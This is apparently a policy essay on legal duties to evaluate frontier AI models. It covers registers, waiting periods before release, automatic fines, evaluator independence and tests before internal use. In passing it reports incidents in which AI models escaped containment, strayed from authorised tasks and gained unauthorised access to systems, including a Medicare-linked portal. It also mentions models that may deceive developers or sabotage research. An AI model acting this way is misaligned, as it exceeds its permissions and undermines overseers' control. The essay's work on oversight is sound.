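There are reasons not to read too much into the delay. OpenAI had just been in the news for losing control of two models and was already under investigation in California, so another failure would have done it far more harm than usual. A model that strays from its authorised tasks is also a bad product. The delay was fairly short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about a model that a company holds back than about one it releases despite a worrying test.

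The Next Web quotes a journalist's more cynical view of the August pause, that it let OpenAI advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and take credit for slowing them down. A Google DeepMind employee took the incidents more seriously but thought only the leading companies were in a position to ease off, and asked whether anyone could imagine xAI slowing down voluntarily. One company's restraint is weak evidence about what its competitors would do, and if the leader slows down, its competitors may even profit more by continuing.

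### Scoring the predictions

Two of the seven predictions have support so far, five are undecided, and nothing has clearly contradicted any of them.

| Prediction | Score in December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nearly every public release gets a risk report | Undecided | GPT-5.3-Codex had one on release, but there is no full count for 2026 |
| 2. Disputes concern coverage and wording | Supported | The Codex dispute and the EU's research exemption |
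| 3. Reports come later or contain less under competition | Undecided | Nobody seems to have compared enough releases |
| 4. Developers loosen commitments more often than they break them | Undecided | Some loosening in 2025, no proven breach, no full count |
| 5. Reviews of internal deployment are the least visible | Supported | The state's summaries are confidential, and the July incidents became public because developers disclosed them |
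| 6. Illinois's auditors usually find substantial compliance | Undecided | The duty to have an audit starts in 2028 |
| 7. Regulators seldom fine developers | Undecided | No known fine, but the EU may open two cases |

If the first prediction had applied to voluntary promises, the record from 2025 would have counted against it. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came within a month, but xAI's on Grok 4 did not, and OpenAI never wrote one for GPT-4.1. These three well-known cases aren't enough to estimate a rate, because the press doesn't cover reports that arrive on time. A list of every large developer's releases in 2026, with the date of each report, would show the rate, and someone could compile it from public sources in a few days.

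Whether the second prediction has held so far depends on which duties count. It was about safety evaluations, and both major disputes about safety duties concern what the rules cover or mean. That supports the prediction, but with only two cases. If the EU's training-data summaries also count, most accusations are about documents that never appeared, because AIAL considers 20 summaries missing.

The Codex release is weak evidence against the third point. OpenAI was trying to regain the lead in AI coding at the time, but it still published its report with the model.

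The fourth is uncertain. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after the July incidents, and if other developers also respond by making their frameworks stricter, the revisions could come to tighten the frameworks more than they loosen them. A ruling against OpenAI in the Codex dispute would establish the first proven breach.

The evidence on the seventh prediction could soon change the most. Three fines would refute it, and fines against OpenAI and Anthropic would make two, with more than a year and a half left. But the Commission would first have to open proceedings, give each company a chance to respond, and win the argument about research. Even then, a fine for failing to contain a model during a test might not count, because it would not necessarily be a fine for a missing or inadequate evaluation.

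## Designing a duty to evaluate frontier models that is carried out

In 2027, legislators will have several chances to write a duty to evaluate frontier models into law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to act on AI, but a public affairs professor quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Australia's government has announced a law, and OpenAI wants California to extend a law that the company supported only after the governor signed it. Evidence from older mandated reviews supports a particular rule for most parts of such a duty, though some of that evidence is limited.

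### Which models the duty covers

An outsider should be able to work out whether the duty applies to a model. Training computation is a crude measure of how dangerous a model is, but developers can count it and inspectors can check the developers' records. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with little revenue, which is exempt from California's heavier duties.

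Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act instead defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health (bill text from Senator Warner's office, 2026). This definition is closer to what legislators worry about, but a developer would have to evaluate a model to learn whether it must submit the model for testing. A developer that did not evaluate its model could honestly say it knew of no such ability.

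A fixed threshold goes out of date as developers learn to get the same capability from less computation. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year. The agency could also have the power to designate a dangerous model below the threshold, as the European Commission can.

A register of models would show how many models each developer has, which New York's planned list of developers won't. The developer would enter each covered model before training it and receive a number for it, and the agency would add the dates when the model was evaluated, first used internally and released. Warner's bill also includes a public registry, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. An entry for an unreleased model would show competitors what a company was building, so the agency could publish just the number of such models and withhold each entry until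 release.

Developers would still judge some cases themselves, such as whether an update changes a model enough to require a new evaluation. For each model it considered exempt, a company would file a short statement, signed by a named executive, giving the computation used and the reason for the exemption. The agency could overrule the company's decision. British military lawyers similarly record why a radio needs no weapons review. Each statement would take a lawyer a few hours, and with only about a dozen developers, an agency could read every one. Requiring these statements would remove most null compliance, except for models that a company hid.

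### What should stop an unevaluated release

| Blocking step | What stops the release | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government licence | The agency has not approved the model | A delay with no fixed end | A backlog leads to exemptions |
| Filing with a waiting period | No complete evaluation is on file, or the agency objects in time | A fixed delay | The agency is too busy to object |
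| Refusal by intermediaries | A cloud provider, app store or public buyer finds no register number | A quick check | The developer reaches customers without them |

A licence gives the most protection if the agency has enough experts. If it doesn't, either reviews hold up every release or officials let companies sell while the companies wait for a decision, as happened with e-cigarettes.

A filing with a waiting period is safer to start with. In the United States, a company that wants to test a drug on people sends the FDA its plans and may begin 30 days later unless the agency orders a hold. A frontier developer would file a report signed by an outside evaluator and then wait, say, 21 days. A clerk can check that the report is there, so evaluations would take place even if the agency had hardly any experts. But a dangerous model could go on sale because nobody read its report in time. The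 agency should also have to reject an incomplete filing within a few days, or it could delay a release indefinitely over a missing form.

Warner's bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model at least 21 days before release, but the government would not have to approve the release and could not insist on safeguards, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. A developer could therefore release a model on schedule even if it alarmed every tester. Other senators' negotiations went further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft with a power to block, and *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent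 harm. But if developers only have to produce that proof on request, the check depends on an official deciding to ask.

Intermediaries work better as a supplement. They could look up a model's registration number as quickly as Chinese app stores do. But Google and Amazon sell cloud computing and also build frontier models, so they would sometimes be checking themselves or a rival. A developer can also avoid their checks by selling through its own website. Governments have no such conflict as buyers and could fairly easily refuse to buy unregistered models, but that would block only their own purchases. None of these intermediaries would normally know how a developer uses a model internally.

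A fixed wait before release delays a company less than it might seem to, which partly answers the objection that any wait would help China. A company that releases four models a year, each three weeks late, ends the year three weeks behind schedule rather than twelve, because it keeps working on the next model during each wait. Waits before internal use slow a company more, since each model helps to build its successor. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models. At four models a year, that could mean up to 56 days without the best model's help, although the previous model would still be available.

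Long waits before deployment put the American lead at real risk, because Chinese open models are only months behind, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would protect that lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off its remote access to data centres and guarding model weights. If China can largely get around those controls, the argument for long waits becomes weaker.

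### What to publish

For each released model, the register should show who tested it, which version they tested, when, and for which dangers. Anyone could then calculate the share of released models that were tested. The results could stay confidential where they would help an attacker. Publishing these entries would cost almost nothing, and a similar register would have prevented most of the confusion over New York's missing audits.

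The Massachusetts Senate has approved a more demanding rule as part of an economic development bill. *Senate No. 3224* (2026), the text of an amendment to that bill, would require outside evaluators to publish their own report within 30 days of delivering it to the developer, so the developer could not hide a bad result by declining to post it. The evaluators would also have to say whether they disagreed with the developer's account of the risks and whether its redactions were appropriate.

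Companies worry about what such reports would reveal. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, called the audit rules in a House AI bill "aggressive" and said they could put trade secrets at risk, according to ArcaMax. That concern is somewhat reasonable for full reports, but it hardly applies to a list of dates and names.

### Automatic fines

A fine should follow automatically when a clerk can establish a violation from the register, such as a model that went on sale with no evaluation on file. The company could appeal, but no official would have to decide whether the case was worth pursuing, as FDA officials must when trial results are overdue. Disputes about the quality of an evaluation would still need an investigation.

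The charge should depend on the company's size. As assumed above, a day's delay costs a company like Anthropic about $9 million. Warner's bill sets a minimum fine of $100,000 a day, and a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, reproduced by Congress.wiki, sets a minimum of $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without complying. Courts could impose more under either bill, but a developer that expected the minimum would save money by paying it instead of delaying deployment. A charge of 10% of daily revenue for each day of violation would be about $18.5 million a day, or about twice the assumed cost of delay. It should be based on revenue from the latest quarter, not the previous year as in the EU.

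Violations in internal use are harder to detect. If the agency discovered one violation in ten, the expected charge would fall to $1.85 million a day, and no plausible fine would offset that. The agency would need someone inside the company, such as a protected whistleblower or a resident evaluator. Automatic charges would sometimes punish clerical errors, so the law should allow a day or two to correct them.

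### Paying for reviewers and finding enough evaluators

Developers' fees should pay for the agency's reviewers. Suppose the agency employs 160 people, the number recommended for the EU's unit, at $300,000 each, and receives 60 filings a year. A fee of $800,000 per filing would cover the $48 million cost. Drug companies pay several times as much for a review. Developers should owe the fee whatever the agency decides, so that the agency has no financial reason to approve models.

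Large incumbents can afford such costs more easily than newcomers can, but one fee would be 0.08% of the $1 billion research budget of the smallest company that Anthropic's spending test would cover. Companies below both size tests would pay nothing. Incumbents may benefit more from their influence over the rules. Anthropic already follows parts of the plan that Amodei recommends, so the law would require less change from it than from some rivals.

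The shortage of outside evaluators is harder to solve. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's proposed federal rules, finds that measurement methods and assessor institutions are among the least specified parts of the proposal, although the rest depends on them.

The number of people needed is not enormous, though. The Massachusetts provision would require an evaluation at least every 120 days, or about three a year. Testing models from the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by December 2025 for four kinds of danger would mean 144 tests a year. If each test took five people four weeks, about 64 full-time evaluators could do them all. They would need to understand biological weapons or advanced hacking, and the developers must not have already hired them. Specialists in this field change jobs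 often. Of the people credited in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law by Singer and colleagues, one writer now works at Anthropic, an adviser is at OpenAI, and another writer has joined the state office that receives developers' incident reports.

California has started to build up the evaluation profession. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law on standards for verification organisations and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). That month, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators. Massachusetts would also have its attorney general support new evaluation organisations and arrange pooled funding. A law could start with biological and cyber risks and add others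 once there are enough evaluators.

### Who chooses the evaluator and the tests

A Massachusetts proposal would let developers hire their evaluators at market rates, but payment could not depend on the result. Evaluators would also have to disclose to the attorney general their funding and any other work they do for the company. These safeguards are useful, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

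The agency would do better to assign evaluators from a registry and pay them from a common fund. The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors randomly, paid them fixed fees from a central pool and re-checked their work at random. Auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it's unclear which mattered most, and measuring pollution is easier than testing a model. An agency may also assign an evaluator who doesn't know the developer's systems, so the developer should be able to object to a particular evaluator for a stated reason.

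Congress is considering weaker protections. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require the largest developers to undergo third-party audits, according to *What They're Saying*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. It would also require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the auditors remain independent of the industry, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. These reports might reveal a loss of independence, but someone would still have to correct it.

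Because tests fixed in law would soon go out of date, the law should name only the dangers and let evaluators choose the tests, using agency guidance that is updated every year. This would give evaluators more room to do easy or superficial work, so the agency should repeat a random sample of their evaluations and drop evaluators whose results it can't reproduce. Massachusetts would also allow public ratings of evaluators based partly on their record of finding real problems.

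Outside access to a model creates a security risk because anyone who can copy its weights can steal them. Warner's bill would have developers hand the weights to the NSA, which would give thieves a second place to steal them from. The Massachusetts text instead lets the developer restrict evaluators' note-taking and copying and require them to work on its premises. These limits protect the weights, but evaluators without notes may struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes. The developer could keep the evaluators' notes in a sealed file that the agency can open.

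### When the duty begins

A duty that begins at release comes too late for some dangers, as the escapes in July 2026 showed. But a full evaluation can't be done before training, because there is no model yet. The duty can instead be split into stages. Before training, the developer would register the planned model and explain how it will contain the model. Before staff use the model for ordinary work, evaluators would test whether it tries to escape, sabotage research or attack other computers. The full evaluation would come before release.

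The law would need to define internal use, because developers constantly try out unfinished versions. The duty could start when anyone outside the team that trains and tests the model begins to use it, or when anyone lets it change the company's code. Companies would argue about the boundary, but their own computer logs record both kinds of use.

Massachusetts would also require evaluation of internal models that are much more capable than anything the developer has released. But it would schedule evaluations by date. A model released the day after an evaluation could be on sale for 120 days before the next one, and the public might wait another month for the report.

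### One release, day by day

The following timetable is for an invented model from a company of Anthropic's size.

| Day | What happens | What the public register shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer has registered the model, filed its containment plan and paid the fee. Training starts, and the agency assigns evaluators. | One more unreleased model |
| 75 | The evaluators start testing an unfinished version at the company. | No change |
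| 90 | Training ends. | No change |
| 104 | After tests for escape and sabotage, researchers begin using the model without internet access. | One more model in internal use after a test |
| 120 | An uplift trial finds that the model gives novices too much help with biological weapons. | No change |
| 134 | The evaluators retest it with new safeguards and are satisfied. | No change |
| 135 | The developer files their signed report, and the 21-day wait begins. | No change |
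| 138 | A clerk confirms that the filing is complete. | No change |
| 156 | The agency has not objected, and the model goes on sale. | The model's number, the evaluators, the dates and the dangers covered |
| 186 | The evaluators publish a redacted report. | A link to the report |

Suppose that without the law the developer would have added the same safeguards and released the model on day 140. The law delays the release by 16 days, which costs the developer about $150 million, far more than the fee. The developer could have avoided the delay by running the uplift trial 16 days earlier. A fixed wait gives developers a reason to bring evaluators in early, whereas now they can leave difficult tests to the end and cut them short. Evaluators would still have to check the finished model, because some abilities may appear late in training.

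If a rival released a model on day 134, the developer might be tempted to skip the wait. Selling its own model from day 135 would bring in about $190 million over 21 days but cost about $390 million in automatic charges. Skipping the wait could become profitable if a new model were worth more than assumed, so the agency should be able to raise the rate.

### How the current proposals compare

| Proposal | Models covered | Who evaluates | When | Power to stop a release |
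|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | Frontier models | Agencies or licensed outsiders, plus embedded evaluators | From the start of training | Yes, including internal use |
| Massachusetts provision | Large developers' models, including some internal ones | Outsiders whom the developer hires | At least every 120 days | None |
| Warner's bill | Models with dangerous abilities | NSA has access | 21 days before release | None |
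| Australian plan | Models of frontier companies operating there | Independent evaluators | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |
| OpenAI's request to California | Models in training or evaluation | The developer monitors its own | During development | None requested |

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) comes closest to the design described here. It proposes a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or deploys one internally, and would give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" at every frontier company. They could see internal use that no register would reveal, though they might grow too close to the companies, as some of Boeing's delegated reviewers did. Amodei also proposes a period in which a much more capable model could not be used to help build its successors. The plan is only an outline, and its power to block models would depend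 on having enough people qualified to judge them.

OpenAI has asked for much less. It wants developers to monitor unreleased models for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose confidential information. That would close the gap that the Hugging Face intrusion exposed, but it would leave developers to monitor themselves. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, OpenAI also objects to the AI language in the Massachusetts bill, which Anthropic supports, and prefers a requirement like the one in Illinois.

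The Massachusetts provision may not become law. The House version of the bill has no AI rules, and negotiators have been working on a compromise since July 30 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). If the two chambers don't agree by January 5, the bill dies.

Australia plans to regulate AI developers after an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that a new regulator would enforce independent evaluation, security controls and rapid reporting of incidents. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations. It has set no date for introducing the legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety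 Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

The Carnegie report accepts California's basic approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government verifies them. It recommends stronger outside evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a response to AI that automates AI research. Those changes would give officials better evidence, but they would do less to ensure that a developer finishes a difficult test before a launch. To ensure that, California would need to block the launch until the test is finished.

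### When a weaker rule does more good

A demanding evaluation protects nobody if developers don't do it. Suppose a strict evaluation catches 60% of serious problems in the models it is used on, but developers run it on only 20% of models. It would catch 12% of all serious problems. A simpler evaluation that catches 25% but is run on 90% of models would catch 22.5%. The gap would be wider if the developers that skipped the strict evaluation had the most dangerous models. But a simple test that can't detect the danger is useless however many developers run it, and it may reassure people who would otherwise have been careful.

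For internal use, a short test and a confidential notice are therefore probably better than a licence, because outsiders can't see who ignores a licence requirement. A lighter duty is probably also better for dangers that evaluators don't yet know how to measure well, such as a model's tendency to deceive its developer. The law could require evaluators to look for these dangers and report what they found, without setting a pass mark. A stricter rule can work for public releases of the largest models, since these are few and everyone can see them.

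Congress could also weaken oversight by replacing state laws that work with a stricter federal law that goes unenforced. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and a House draft called the Great American AI Act would suspend state rules on model development for three years while making federal testing voluntary, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Congress to set a minimum and let states go further. Anthropic would allow an override only if the federal rules matched or exceeded the strongest measures in its own proposal, but that condition doesn't cover whether the rules are enforced. Congress could instead keep the state laws in force until a federal register shows that developers are filing their evaluations on time.
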